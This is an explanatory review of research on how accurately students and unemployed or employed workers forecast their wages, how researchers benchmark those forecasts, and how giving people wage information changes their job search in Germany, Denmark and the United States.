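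The result depends partly on when students answer. Students at least two years from graduation expected about 7 percent more than final-year students. Jerrim pooled all years to get a large enough sample. Comparing year groups doesn't prove that students learn, because some of the most optimistic may have dropped out before the final year. *Examining Income Expectations in the College and Early Post-College Periods* avoids this problem by following the same students over time. The students' beliefs about future income became more accurate both during college and after they left.

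Misunderstanding tax can lead students to underestimate salaries rather than overestimate them. *The Importance of Tax Adjustments When Evaluating Wage Expectations* reports that more than 2,000 applicants to Saarland University in Germany underestimated starting salaries by about 18 percent, largely because they misunderstood the tax system. For example, an applicant who knows that graduates take home €2,000 a month might put the gross salary at €2,550 when it is actually €3,100, and so appear pessimistic despite being right about take-home pay.

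Students may also correctly predict who will earn more, even if they misjudge the amounts. Frick and Maihaus (2016), in *The structure and determinants of expected and actual starting salaries*, compared the starting salaries that 74,000 German students expected with those that 11,000 graduates received. Most of the characteristics they examined had similar effects on expected and actual pay, though some important ones did not. At Duke University, Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues (2020), in *Ex ante returns and occupational choice*, found that students' beliefs about earnings were highly informative about what they later earned. As with job seekers' forecasts of finding work, beliefs can be informative and still be too high on average.

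### Income ten years later

Students are much less accurate about pay later in their careers than about their starting pay. Smith and Powell (1990) asked 400 students at two Midwestern universities to predict their first salary and their pay ten years later. Jerrim (2010) reports in *Who Has Realistic Income Expectations* that the students were realistic about the first salary but overestimated the later one by around 40 percent. The same students answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap in accuracy.

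Small errors about wage growth compound over time. Suppose a student correctly expects to start at €2,500 a month but thinks her pay will grow by 7 percent a year when it will grow by 3 percent. She expects to earn €4,920 a month after ten years but earns €3,360, so her forecast is 46 percent too high.

Jerrim tested such long-range forecasts on 4,434 men from a national sample of Americans. In 1994, when they were 20, the men reported the total annual income they expected at 30. Jerrim left women out because it was unclear whether their answers allowed for years out of work or in part-time jobs.

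Jerrim based the benchmark on the same men's later wages rather than on those of an older generation. The men had reported their pay only up to age 26, so Jerrim used a regression on each man's wage history to estimate his pay at 30. The estimates averaged $29,600, close to the $28,900 that 30-year-old men earned in a large national survey. They were less reliable for individuals, so Jerrim compared only groups. For one man, two methods of projecting his wages gave results $15,000 apart.

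| | Expected at 30 | Estimated at 30 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $40,000 | $26,695 | 50% |
| Mean | $50,312 | $29,600 | about 70% |

The mean error is larger because a few men expected very high incomes; one in a hundred expected more than $200,000. Comparing the means is also less exact than comparing the medians because the estimated mean covers only wages, but other income would add only about $500.

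Students can look too pessimistic when researchers compare their expectations with a published mean, because a few high earners can pull the mean above the median. Suppose nine history graduates earn €2,500 and one earns €7,500, so the mean is €3,000. A student who expects €2,500 has matched the earnings of nine of the ten graduates exactly, but a researcher who uses the mean will record her estimate as 17 percent too low.

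Inflation could account for much of the American error. Jerrim assumed that the men answered in 1994 dollars, since they had just reported their income for 1993. If they had instead allowed for inflation of 2.5 percent a year, the $40,000 they expected would be worth about $31,250 in 1994 dollars, and the median overestimate would fall from 50 to 17 percent.

Some evidence suggests that students don't add inflation to their forecasts. Brunello, Lucifora and Winter-Ebmer (2001), in *The Wage Expectations of European College Students*, found that students who expected to graduate late also expected lower starting pay. If they had been adding inflation, a later start should have raised their estimates. But a delay of a year or two adds little inflation, so this is weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead.

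The students' expected occupations also suggest that their optimism was real. Among the American men still studying at 20, 8.5 percent expected to be artists or entertainers at 30, but only 2.5 percent worked in those occupations at 26. Jerrim valued each occupation at its national median wage and found that the students' expected jobs paid about 25 percent more than their actual ones. They overestimated their pay by about 50 percent in total, so perhaps half of the error came from expecting a better-paid occupation. The true share may be smaller, because some men will have moved into better jobs between 26 and 30.

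Already earning a wage did not make people's predictions more accurate. Men who were working at 20 overestimated their income at 30 by about 60 percent. Students with jobs were no more accurate than other students.

### Students who do not finish

About 30 percent of the American men who were students at 20 had no degree by 26. This matters because researchers who ask students about future pay usually don't tell them whether to assume they will graduate.

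Suppose 100 people start a degree. At 30, the 70 who graduate earn €3,000 a month and the 30 who drop out earn €2,100, so the average is €2,730. Every student knows these figures and her own 70 percent chance of finishing. When researchers ask what they expect to earn at 30, some students take the question to mean their pay if they graduate and answer €3,000, while others allow for the risk of dropping out and answer €2,730.

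| What the student has in mind | Answer | Compared with graduates | Compared with all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if she graduates | €3,000 | correct | €270 too high |
| Average pay, allowing for dropping out | €2,730 | €270 too low | correct |

Both answers are accurate, but a researcher who compares either one with the wrong group's pay will find an error. Comparing the first answer with the pay of everyone who started makes students look 10 percent too optimistic, and comparing the second with graduates' pay makes them look 9 percent too pessimistic.

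Real students may underestimate their risk of dropping out. The New York University students put their chance of never graduating at less than 3 percent on average, which may be reasonable at a selective university. If the 100 students in the example put theirs at 3 percent, they would expect to earn €2,973 on average, which is €243 too much. The whole error would come from overestimating their chance of graduating, because they know what graduates and dropouts earn.

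Comparing this forecast only with graduates' pay would nearly hide the mistake, since €2,973 is just €27 below €3,000. Studies that check first-salary forecasts against surveys of graduates miss this kind of mistake, which may be another reason students look more accurate in them.

When Jerrim separated graduates from dropouts, many graduates were fairly accurate. Those in mathematics, engineering, computer science and the physical sciences overestimated their income at 30 by less than 10 percent on average. Business graduates overestimated by about 30 percent, and business students who dropped out by about 75 percent. Art and journalism students who dropped out overestimated by 130 percent.

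These figures make graduates look better informed than they were when they answered. In the example, if all 100 students allow for the risk of dropping out and predict €2,730, the 30 who later drop out will seem 30 percent too optimistic and the 70 who graduate will seem 9 percent too pessimistic, although all of them gave the same correct answer. Some of the gap between graduates and dropouts therefore comes from what happened after the interview.

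Jerrim also points out that causation may run the other way, because students who overestimated their future earnings may have left once they learned what a degree was likely to earn them. Leaving could then be a sensible decision. Gong, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2019) explain that starting college is generally worth more when students resolve their uncertainty about future income quickly. A student who finds out in the first year that the degree won't pay off can leave before spending three more years on it.

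### Courses they did not take

To understand why students choose a subject, economists need to know what the students think they would earn in others. Arcidiacono, Hotz and colleagues (2014), in *Ex Ante Returns and Occupational Choice*, asked male Duke undergraduates what they would expect to earn in majors and occupations they hadn't chosen. Wiswall and Zafar asked students what they would expect to earn if they graduated in each of four groups of subjects, or never graduated.

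Suppose Nora says that she would earn €3,200 if she had studied economics, while economics graduates earn €3,800 on average. She may be underestimating what economists earn, or she may know that she is weak at mathematics and would have done worse than the people who chose the subject. The Duke data support the second explanation in general, since Arcidiacono and colleagues found signs that students choose occupations in which they expect to gain. If so, average pay in an occupation is too high a benchmark for people who avoided it, and their accurate answers about it would look pessimistic.

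The same difficulty affects estimates of the return to a degree. Brunello and colleagues surveyed 6,829 students at 32 universities in ten European countries. The students stated what they expected to earn with their degree and what they would have earned if they had started work straight after school. They overestimated the return compared with the actual pay gap between graduates and people without a degree.

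But the actual gap may not be the right benchmark for a student. If people who go to university would have earned more than other school leavers anyway, their true gain is smaller than the gap, and they overestimate it by even more than the comparison suggests. If the people who go are those who gain most from a degree, their true gain could be larger than the gap, which would justify some of their apparent optimism.

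Students may also have given less thought to the majors they rejected. In *Labor Market Expectations and Major Choice for Low-Income, First-Generation College Students* (Ruder and Van Noy, 2017), American students who were shown what graduates earn lowered their own expectations mostly for majors they hadn't chosen.

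## Which groups misjudge their wages most?

Unemployed German women expected to earn about 17 percent less in their next job than men of the same age, education, family situation, region, last wage and work history. This could mean that the women were too modest, that the men were too hopeful, or that both groups correctly foresaw lower pay for women. Caliendo and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because they compared each person's expectation with a benchmark based on what similar people of the same sex went on to earn. The benchmark therefore includes any pay gap between men and women, whatever its cause.

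Six regressions on the survey respondents each estimate how much a characteristic matters when the others are equal. The figures are in hundredths of a log unit, so they are roughly percentages.

| Regression | What it explains | Same benchmark? | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected wage | no | −17.2 |
| 2 | Expected wage minus benchmark | yes | −8.6 |
| 3 | As 2, counting every underestimate as zero | yes | −6.7 |
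| 4 | As 2, counting every overestimate as zero | yes | −1.9 |
| 5 | As 3, with personality added | yes | −6.4 |
| 6 | As 4, with personality added | yes | −1.9 |

In regressions 3 and 4, most of the 8.6 gap between men and women arises because men overestimate their wages more than women with the same benchmark do, and the rest because women underestimate theirs more.

Separating overestimates from underestimates can reveal errors that cancel out in the average. Married people, for example, were only 0.2 points more optimistic than unmarried people with the same benchmark, but their overestimates were 1.5 points larger and their underestimates 1.3 points larger. This is probably because the researchers had to infer each couple's tax class, and a wrong guess can make an accurate person seem to overestimate or underestimate their wage.

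Caliendo and colleagues conclude that men's higher pay explains about half of the 17 percent gap and men's greater optimism explains the rest. That conclusion depends heavily on comparing both men and women to the same benchmark.

### How the more optimistic group can change

Suppose 100 shop assistants and 100 electricians lose their jobs, and everyone's benchmark is either €1,000 or €1,400.

| | Benchmark €1,000 | Benchmark €1,400 | Average overestimate |
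|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistants | 75 people, who expect €1,250 | 25 people, who expect €1,450 | €200 |
| Electricians | 25 people, who expect €1,300 | 75 people, who expect €1,500 | €150 |

At any given benchmark, electricians are €50 more optimistic than shop assistants. But shop assistants are €50 more optimistic on average, because most of them have low benchmarks, and in both occupations people with low benchmarks overestimate more. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

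Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. The overall averages show which group is heading for the bigger disappointment, which an employment office may want to know. Comparing people with the same benchmark shows whether the two groups judge equal prospects differently.

The German figures for men and women contain the same reversal. Women expect 17.2 points less than men, but only 8.6 points less than men with the same benchmark, so the other 8.6 points must come from women's lower benchmarks. In regression 2, expectations rise by only 0.456 points for each point on the benchmark, so women's benchmarks must be 8.6/0.456, or 18.9 points, lower than those of similar men. Because women's expectations are 17.2 points lower and their benchmarks are 18.9 points lower, women are about 2 points more optimistic than men. This difference is so small that the two sexes are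 best described as equally optimistic on average.

Men look more optimistic in regression 2 partly because it compares men and women with equal benchmarks. A man normally has a higher benchmark than a woman with the same education and last wage, so if their benchmarks are equal, something else in his record must be worse, such as fewer months of work in earlier years. If neither pays much attention to such details, he will overestimate more than she does, even though they think about their prospects in the same way.

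Errors in the benchmark can have the same effect. Suppose that women correctly expect €1,200 and men correctly expect €1,400, but each recorded benchmark is €100 too high or too low. The people with a recorded benchmark of €1,300 are then women whose benchmark is too high and men whose benchmark is too low. Within this group, men seem €200 more optimistic than women, although everyone's expectation is correct. Averages for all men and all women don't have this problem, because the errors cancel out within each sex.

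### Education, citizenship and past unemployment

The next table shows the same calculation for the other groups in the German study, with the last column derived from the two before it. Each comparison holds the other characteristics, including the last wage, constant.

| Comparison | Expected wage | Optimism, same benchmark | Optimism, benchmarks as they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −17.2 | −8.6 | +1.7 |
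| Graduates and people with no qualification after school | +26.6 | +13.5 | −2.1 |
| Ages 45 to 55 and ages 16 to 24 | +7.2 | +2.7 | −2.7 |
| East and West Germans | −8.1 | −1.5 | +6.4 |
| German citizens and foreigners | −2.6 | −4.6 | −7.0 |
| Two recent spells of unemployment and none | +1.1 | −2.5 | −6.8 |

Caliendo and colleagues describe highly educated people as more prone to overoptimism, citing research that found the same about investment decisions. Graduates are more overoptimistic than unqualified people with the same benchmark, but their benchmarks are so much higher that their average overestimate is, if anything, slightly smaller than that of unqualified people. This fits the finding that optimism shrinks as predicted wages rise.

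The results for foreigners and for people with repeated unemployment are more robust, because they point the same way in both columns. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that citizens understand the German labour market better than foreigners do. Citizens overestimated less than foreigners with the same benchmark, by 3.2 points, but they also underestimated more, by 1.4 points. Because most people's expectations are too high, citizens' lower expectations are still closer to the benchmark on average.

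In Denmark, graduates were more optimistic even without an adjustment for the benchmark. Figures from Altmann and colleagues imply that about 31 percent of graduates overestimated similar workers' pay by more than 15 percent, compared with 19 percent of other respondents. Graduates were also less likely to underestimate it by that much (16 percent compared with 21 percent). Danish men were slightly more likely than women to make large errors in either direction. About 26 percent of men and 24 percent of women were strong optimists, and 21 percent of men and 17 percent of women were strong pessimists.

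The Danish and German results for graduates may differ because the German regressions compare people who had the same last wage. Danish graduates may have lost better-paid jobs than non-graduates, and job seekers tend to expect a wage close to their last one.

### Personality

Findings about personality need more caution than those about sex or education, because the German benchmark doesn't account for personality. But among people with the same benchmark, the only trait associated with higher pay was an internal locus of control, so optimism linked to the other traits probably reflects how people judge their prospects.

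Openness had the strongest link with overestimating wages. For each one-unit higher score, extraverted people also overestimated by 0.5 points more, while neurotic people overestimated by 0.9 points less and conscientious people by 0.8 points less.

They are small differences, however. With personality included, the regression explained 25.7 percent of the variation in overestimates, compared with 24.8 percent without it.

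### Men and women in other surveys

Americans who answered the New York Fed's labour market survey between 2015 and 2019 also overestimated their wage offers, men by more than women. *Labor Market Beliefs and the Gender Wage Gap* (Braun and Figueiredo, 2022) found that men expected over $6 an hour more than they were offered, and women about $4.80 more. Among men, 75 percent overestimated their offers, compared with 69 percent of women.

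The dollar figures don't show that men's errors were larger in proportion to their pay. If men's offers averaged $30 an hour and women's $24, both sexes would have overestimated by 20 percent. The size of the errors depends on how researchers select and clean the answers. Conlon and colleagues, who used an overlapping period of the same survey and dropped cases with very large gaps, found an average overestimate of only $1.80.

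Among people with similar characteristics, employed women expected wage offers about 20 percent lower than employed men did, and the gap was 27 percent among people without jobs. That larger gap may partly reflect working hours, because Braun and Figueiredo assumed that everyone without a job had full-time work in mind. A woman who expected $20,000 a year for 20 hours a week would count as expecting $9.62 an hour instead of $19.23.

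Business students at Boston University showed a similar difference. Cortés, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Differences in Job Search and the Earnings Gap*, surveyed students twice before they graduated and again eight months afterwards. Both men and women earned less than they had expected, and men overestimated their pay by more. Both lowered their expectations during the search, but men took longer to reach realistic ones. Women accepted their first job about a month earlier than men. If waiting longer got men better-paid offers, the gap between their expected and actual pay would understate their original optimism.

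Researchers can measure overconfidence more exactly in a laboratory. Cortés and colleagues had students at Arizona State University do a timed typing task and then receive up to five job offers. The fastest quarter of typists were more likely to receive high offers, but participants didn't know whether they were in that group. In each round, the researchers asked participants how likely they thought they were to be in the fastest quarter, and compared their answers with the truth. Men demanded higher wages than women in every round. Overconfidence and willingness to take risks together accounted for about a third of the difference in the first round.

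Reuben, Wiswall and Zafar (2013), in *Preferences and Biases in Educational Choices and Labor Market Expectations*, used a similar task with 246 students at New York University. Students in groups of four added numbers for four minutes and then estimated their chance of having scored highest in the group. The researchers calculated each student's true chance by comparing the student's score with those of 100,000 randomly drawn groups. Men overstated their chance by 14 percentage points on average and women by 6.

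Overconfident students also expected to earn more. Overconfidence and a taste for competition together accounted for about 18 percent of the gap between men's and women's expected earnings. Neither trait was linked to what students thought the average graduate earned. Overconfidence therefore seems to affect how students see their own place in the market rather than their knowledge of it.

Whether the expected earnings were accurate is another matter, because the students were too young for the researchers to observe their later pay.

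| Age | Women's expected earnings compared with men's | Actual gap among American graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% lower | 17% lower |
| 45 | 23% lower | 36% lower |

At 30, the gap the students expected was close to the actual one, so women's lower expectations may be realistic. At 45, they expected a much smaller gap than the one among older graduates. If men correctly expected to earn $100,000 at 45, women would expect $77,000 but earn $64,000 if the gap stayed the same, so women would be more optimistic than men. However, the gap at 45 may shrink by the time these students reach that age, and graduates of a selective university may differ from graduates in general.

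Satlukal, Briel and colleagues, in *Overconfidence and Gender Differences in Wage Expectations*, also found that women expected lower wages and were less overconfident than men, in their case among German university applicants. They used a decomposition, which splits the average gap between two groups into a part that comes from measured differences between them and a part that remains. It attributed 7.6 percent of the gender gap in expected wages to overconfidence, which would be about 1 percentage point if the gap were 15 percent.

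Jäger and colleagues found little difference by age, sex or education in how accurately employed Germans judged their outside options. But even in their largest regression, with 419 respondents, the slope between beliefs and benchmarks had a standard error of 0.021. If they had split those respondents into equal halves, the difference between the two slopes would have had a standard error of about 0.04, so they could have missed a real difference of 0.05.

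It is well established that women expect lower pay than men, but less clear that they judge their pay more accurately. The best evidence that they do comes from the Boston students, whose expectations the researchers could compare with pay. The German data support this only among people with the same benchmark.

### East and West Germans

In the German study of job seekers, East Germans expected wages 8 percent lower than similar West Germans did, but their benchmarks were about 14 percent lower. They were therefore about 6 percentage points more optimistic on average, though slightly less optimistic than West Germans with the same benchmark.

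Balleer, Duernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Expectations and Labor Market Outcomes*, found East Germans to be more pessimistic about whether they would have a job, not about what it would pay. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which asked people every two years from 1999 to 2015 how likely they were to lose or find a job in the next two years.

| | Average stated chance | Actual share |
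|---|---|---|
| Employed East Germans leaving their job | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Employed West Germans leaving their job | 17.8% | 13.3% |
| Unemployed East Germans finding work | 51.8% | 52.4% |
| Unemployed West Germans finding work | 60.8% | 50.4% |

East Germans were too worried about losing their jobs but almost exactly right about their chance of finding one. West Germans were less worried about losing their jobs but overestimated their chance of finding one by 10 percentage points. East Germans were more pessimistic overall, but they were also more accurate about finding work.

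East Germans' excess worry about losing their jobs was 7.6 points greater than West Germans', but the gap fell to 3.4 points when Balleer and colleagues dropped everyone who answered 0 or 100 percent. Between East Germans and similar West Germans, the gap was 8.2 points among people born before 1950 and 3.6 points among those born in the 1980s. Balleer and colleagues suggest that life under communism and the upheaval of reunification may have left older East Germans more pessimistic, though their data can't establish the cause.

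### Low predicted wages or high past wages?

The German and Danish studies of job seekers seem to differ on who is most optimistic. In Germany, people with the lowest predicted wages were the most optimistic. In Denmark, people who had earned a lot or had been out of work for at least six months misjudged their wages most.

The results are compatible because Caliendo and colleagues sorted people by the wage they could expect, while Altmann and colleagues sorted them by their last wage and how long ago they lost it. Suppose everyone expects to earn their last wage again, and the four groups below are equally large.

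| Last and expected wage | Benchmark | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| €1,400 | €1,200 | €200 |
| €1,400 | €1,600 | −€200 |
| €1,600 | €1,200 | €400 |
| €1,600 | €1,600 | €0 |

People with the low benchmark overestimate their wages by €300 on average, while those with the high benchmark underestimate them by €100. When the same four groups are split by last wage instead, people with the high last wage overestimate by €200 on average, and those with the low last wage are right on average. The most optimistic people are those whose benchmark is furthest below their last wage.

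The German regressions show this too. Among people with the same benchmark, those whose last wage was 10 percent higher were about 2.1 points more optimistic. Without holding the benchmark constant, the difference was about 0.8 points, because their expectations were 3.3 percent higher and their benchmarks only 2.5 percent higher. In Denmark, where a high last wage raises the next wage even less, the strong optimists had previously earned about 41,600 kroner a month and the strong pessimists about 24,700.

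Time out of work matters because the last wage stays the same while the benchmark falls. But time out of work alone doesn't distinguish optimists from pessimists. In Denmark, strong optimists had been unemployed for 7.0 months on average and strong pessimists for 6.7.

### How many groups can one survey compare?

Researchers who compare many groups may find some differences by chance. Regression 2 in the German study estimates 16 differences besides the effect of the benchmark. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

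The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16 tests, a difference must be about three standard errors from zero, instead of two. The differences by sex, university degree, citizenship and last wage pass this stricter test, but those by age and region don't. The difference for people with two spells of unemployment just misses it, at about 2.8 standard errors, but passes easily when only overestimates count.

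The number of people in each group matters as much as the size of the survey. Only about 320 of the 5,376 German respondents, or 6 percent, were foreigners. The standard error for citizenship is therefore twice that for sex, and the gap, estimated at 4.6 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 points. Combining characteristics shrinks groups quickly. If the characteristics were unrelated, the sample would contain only about 26 foreign women with degrees. With a typical spread of 28 points in optimism, their average would have a standard error of 5.5 points.

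Small groups also produce exaggerated findings. If those 26 women were really 5 points more optimistic than everyone else, the estimated difference would be statistically significant only if chance pushed it above 10.8 points. A researcher who reported only significant results would report a gap at least twice the true one.

Testing each group separately can also mislead. In the New York Fed data, D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues rejected rational expectations for women but not for men. But men's and women's average errors differed by only 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that women were less accurate.

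Even the well-established group differences do little to predict an individual's optimism. The benchmark and all the characteristics in regression 2 together explain 24 percent of the variation in optimism among German job seekers. If optimism has a standard deviation of about 30 points, the man would be more optimistic in about 59 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman with the same benchmark and other characteristics.

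## Does correcting a wage expectation change what people do?

People who expect too high a wage may turn down jobs they should take, and those who expect too low a wage may settle too soon. If so, telling people what similar workers earn should change how they search and how quickly they find work. Comparing optimists with other people can't show whether this information has those effects.

Suppose Jana is still looking for work after six months, while another bookkeeper with the same benchmark but a lower expectation found a job months ago. Jana's optimism may have made her too choosy. Or she may have savings that let her wait, and people with savings may be more hopeful. The other bookkeeper may also have expected less because she had already received poor offers, in which case her search shaped her expectation rather than the reverse.

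### Optimism and job finding in Germany

German optimists sent slightly more applications than similar people but did not find work more often. The table compares each group with people who expected exactly their benchmark wage, using curves that Caliendo and colleagues fitted to the data while holding the benchmark and personal characteristics constant.

| Expected wage | Share who thought a job within six months "very likely" | Share who found one |
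|---|---|---|
| 26% below benchmark | 4.6 points lower | 2.5 points lower |
| 35% above benchmark | 4.9 points higher | 0.4 points lower |
| 82% above benchmark | 10.0 points higher | 3.7 points lower |

People with fairly accurate expectations found work most often. The differences are small compared with the overall job-finding rate of 56 percent, and they could reflect savings, health or anything else missing from the records.

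Caliendo and colleagues also found evidence that job search can affect expectations. They compared neighbouring employment-office districts and found that people in the stricter ones sent more applications and expected higher wages, although their later pay was no higher. In those districts, optimists overestimated their pay by more and pessimists underestimated it by less.

People didn't choose how strict their district was, so the pressure to search probably raised their expectations. Part of the link between optimism and applications may therefore exist because searching makes people more optimistic. The comparison would mislead if strict districts differed from their neighbours in other ways, but the researchers found no sign of this in local conditions, job seekers' characteristics or other office policies.

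### What search theory predicts

Altmann and colleagues use a model in which an unemployed person chooses how hard to search, s, and the worst job worth accepting, v̄. The value of being unemployed is

U = max { b − γ(s) + ρ [ U + ∫ (v − U) dF(v; s) ] }, where the integral runs over all jobs with v above v̄.

Here b is what the person lives on while unemployed, γ(s) is the cost of searching, and ρ discounts the future. The value of a job, v, includes its pay and features such as location. F describes the offers the person believes they will get, which improve with effort. The integral is the expected gain from an acceptable offer.

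A simplified example shows why wage expectations affect which offers people accept. Suppose Paul receives €900 a month in benefits and is offered a job at €1,300 a month. If he refuses, he will spend another month on benefits and then take the next offer. He compares his total income over the next year. If he expects the next offer to be €1,500, he would receive 900 + 11 × 1,500, or €17,400, by refusing and €15,600 by accepting, so he refuses. If he learns that people like him are offered €1,300 on average, he expects only €15,200 from refusing, so he accepts. His reservation wage, the lowest offer he would accept, falls from €1,450 to €1,267.

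The effect on effort is harder to predict. Paul has less reason to search if jobs pay less than he thought. But if more effort brings better offers, he may search harder to find one of the few good ones. The Danish model allows for either response. The model that Caliendo and colleagues use predicts, under standard assumptions, that optimists send more applications, so correcting their expectations could make them search less.

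Pessimists who learn that they can expect higher wages should raise their reservation wage. They would then refuse more offers and, unless something else changed, take longer to find work.

### The Danish experiment

Altmann and colleagues asked 9,247 Danes to guess what similar workers earned. They then showed a random 4,628 of them a bar chart with the true average beside their own guess, while the other 4,619 did not see this chart. Finally, everyone stated the wage they expected in their next offer, their reservation wage and the concessions they would make to get a job.

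The researchers linked the answers to records of what people did next. The state job site, jobnet.dk, logs which adverts people open, and benefit recipients must register their applications there. Employers report jobs, hours and pay.

The table shows how seeing the average affected people whose guesses were more than 15 percent off. Each figure compares them with people who made similar errors but did not see the average.

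| Outcome | Guessed too high (2,323 people) | Guessed too low (1,723 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wage in next offer | −3.8% | about +5% |
| Reservation wage | −1.6% | +3.9% |
| Job adverts opened in the following week | +26% | no clear change |
| Willing to move or commute far | no clear change | −4.7 points |
| Share in work, average over three months | +3.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Share in work, average over six months | +3.9 points | smaller, not significant |
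| Total earnings over six months | +9% | +11% |
| Hourly pay in the new job | about −3% | no clear change |

The effects on earnings and hourly pay are only weakly significant, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.10. The information had no clear effect on employment among people whose guesses had been closer to the truth.

As the theory suggests, the optimists demanded lower wages. They also searched harder, which the theory had left open. The 26 percent increase in adverts was only 0.4 adverts on a base of about 1.5, on one of several job sites, so the lower wage demands probably mattered more than the extra searching. In earlier studies, a 1 percent lower reservation or target wage went with a 1.9 to 7.7 percent rise in job finding. A 1.6 percent cut would then raise employment by 3 to 12 percent, and the actual rise over six months was 11 percent.

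It is less clear that the optimists were better off. Those who saw the average earned about 6,300 kroner more over the six months because more of them worked. But if everyone eventually found a job at around 30,000 kroner a month and the 3 percent pay gap persisted, they would earn about 900 kroner a month less than the others and lose their early gain after another seven months. The researchers did not follow them long enough to find out whether this happened.

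### Why did pessimists find work faster?

The pessimists became choosier, as the theory predicts, but they also found work sooner, which Altmann and colleagues call surprising. Their explanation is that the pessimists became choosier about location as well as pay, and that searching nearer home worked better.

Several results support this. The share of people working in their own municipality rose by 4.5 percentage points over three months, while the share working elsewhere did not change. Employment rose by 11 points among people who had been applying for jobs more than 10 kilometres away on average, but barely changed among those who had already searched locally.

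Danes' job applications within their own municipality succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for applications outside their wider region. At these rates, switching a tenth of their effort from distant to local jobs would improve the chances of someone who had applied only for distant jobs by 13 percent, and of someone who had split their effort equally by 8 percent. Employment among the pessimists rose by 13 percent over three months, so better targeting could explain the whole effect only if most of them had been searching far away. The calculation also assumes that distant applications fail because of the distance. If people apply locally when they know the employer and further away when they have run out of good options, switching would help less.

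In 2025 the researchers asked another group of unemployed Danes how well local and distant applications work. They thought distant applications worked better, the opposite of what the application records show. The wage information may therefore have helped the pessimists by accident, because it led them away from distant jobs whose prospects they had overrated.

The pessimists demanded higher pay but did not earn more per hour. Their advantage in employment faded within six months, so the information seems mainly to have helped them find jobs sooner, and many of them would have found those jobs anyway.

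The optimists had also earned much more in their last jobs than the pessimists. The experiment can show that information helped each group, but not whether good and bad news would affect the same person so differently.

### Students about to enter the labour market

Jiang and Zen's results were closer to the standard theory. In August and September 2022 they surveyed 1,110 final-year students at Berkeley and showed a random half of them the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of starting salaries for recent graduates in their subject. Ninety percent of students had overestimated the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among students who saw the information, those who had overestimated the median by 10 percent lowered their reservation wage by about 2.3 percent, and those who had underestimated it by 10 percent raised theirs by as much.

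By the following summer, 531 of the students had reported what they were doing. The researchers used the random information as an instrument to isolate changes in the reservation wage that came only from what students had learned. Among students with jobs, a 1 percent higher reservation wage led to 1.3 percent higher total pay, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.7 percent. A 1 percent higher reservation wage also lowered the probability of having a job by about 0.6 percentage points, but this effect could be due to chance.

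An increase in pay of 1.3 percent is suspiciously large. If a student raises the lowest salary she will accept from $60,000 to $60,600, her average acceptable offer normally rises by less than $600, because most of the offers she would accept were already above $60,600. The estimate may be imprecise. The method also assumes that information affects jobs and pay only through the reservation wage, but in Denmark information also changed how many job adverts people viewed and how far from home they searched. Students who learn that their subject pays well might likewise apply to better employers or negotiate harder.

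### Employees considering a move

Researchers have tested similar information on people with jobs, but so far only by asking what they intend to do. In an online experiment, Jäger and colleagues told a random group of German employees what workers with similar characteristics earned in the same labour market. The employees changed their beliefs about both other people's pay and what they themselves could earn elsewhere. When the information raised the wage they expected elsewhere by 10 percentage points, their stated chance of quitting rose by 2.6 points.

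The researchers calculate that correcting the beliefs of workers at low-paying firms, who underestimate their outside options by about 10 percentage points, would raise quits by about 11 percent. This assumes that people do what they say they will in a survey. They may not, because looking for a job takes time and an employer may match the outside offer.

*Search Costs, Outside Options, and On-the-Job Search* (Miano, 2025) found that telling employees the median wage in their occupation did not change their intention to look for another job. The study surveyed about 2,500 American employees and showed a random group the median, both nationally and where they lived. This group corrected their beliefs about the median, and those who had underestimated it expected to gain slightly more from changing jobs.

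In the same survey, employees who expected to gain more from moving were much more likely to say they would look for a new job, and no other belief predicted their intentions as well. That correlation could be misleading, because people who already want to leave may overstate the pay elsewhere. However, the experiment barely changed what people expected to gain, so it was a weak test of whether that expectation matters. An employee may also learn less about her own prospects from the median pay for her entire occupation than from the pay of workers like her, which could explain why the German information had more effect.

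Miano told another random group how much time and money recent job changers in similar occupations had spent on their search. This made women more willing to look for a job, but had no clear effect on respondents as a whole. Women had expected a longer search than men had, although among recent job changers, women and men had searched for about the same length of time. Wrong beliefs about the time and money a search takes may hold some employees back more than wrong beliefs about pay.

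### When realism discourages people

Optimism can also keep people searching, so correcting it could do harm. Caliendo and colleagues cite two African studies in which this seems to have happened. In Uganda, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found that a programme introducing job seekers to potential employers made them less optimistic about their prospects, and they searched less. In South Africa, Abhijit Banerjee and Sandra Sequeira found that subsidised transport for job searches led job seekers to revise their beliefs and become discouraged.

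These programmes did more than correct wage expectations, because meeting employers or travelling to look for work can also teach people that jobs are scarce. That gives them less reason to search, whereas people who learn that pay is lower than they thought can respond by accepting a lower wage.

Giving up the search was also harder for Danish job seekers. They usually had to register at least two applications a week to keep their benefits. Even badly disappointed optimists had a lot to gain from working, because they had earned about 41,600 kroner a month on average before losing their jobs, while unemployment insurance is capped at about 20,400.

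In Germany, by contrast, people with the lowest predicted wages overestimated their pay the most. For some of them, a realistic job might pay little more than benefits, and they could stop searching if they knew this. The Danish results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an employment office told low-paid workers what wages to expect.

### How far people trust the benchmark

The Danish respondents treated the average for similar workers as information about themselves. Even those who had guessed it almost exactly became more certain of their own forecasts. Those who had guessed wrong changed their forecasts by only 12 to 34 percent of their error. In Berkeley, students who saw the median changed their own expected salary by about 37 percent of their error.

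Such partial corrections could reflect either private information or resistance to the news. Among Danes who did not see the average and later found work, those who had overestimated similar workers' pay by 10 percent more overestimated their own next wage by only about 2.9 percent more. This suggests that someone who saw the average after guessing 10 percent too high for similar workers needed to lower her own forecast by only about 3 percent to make it accurate. That is 29 percent of the error, which is within the range of the corrections people actually made.

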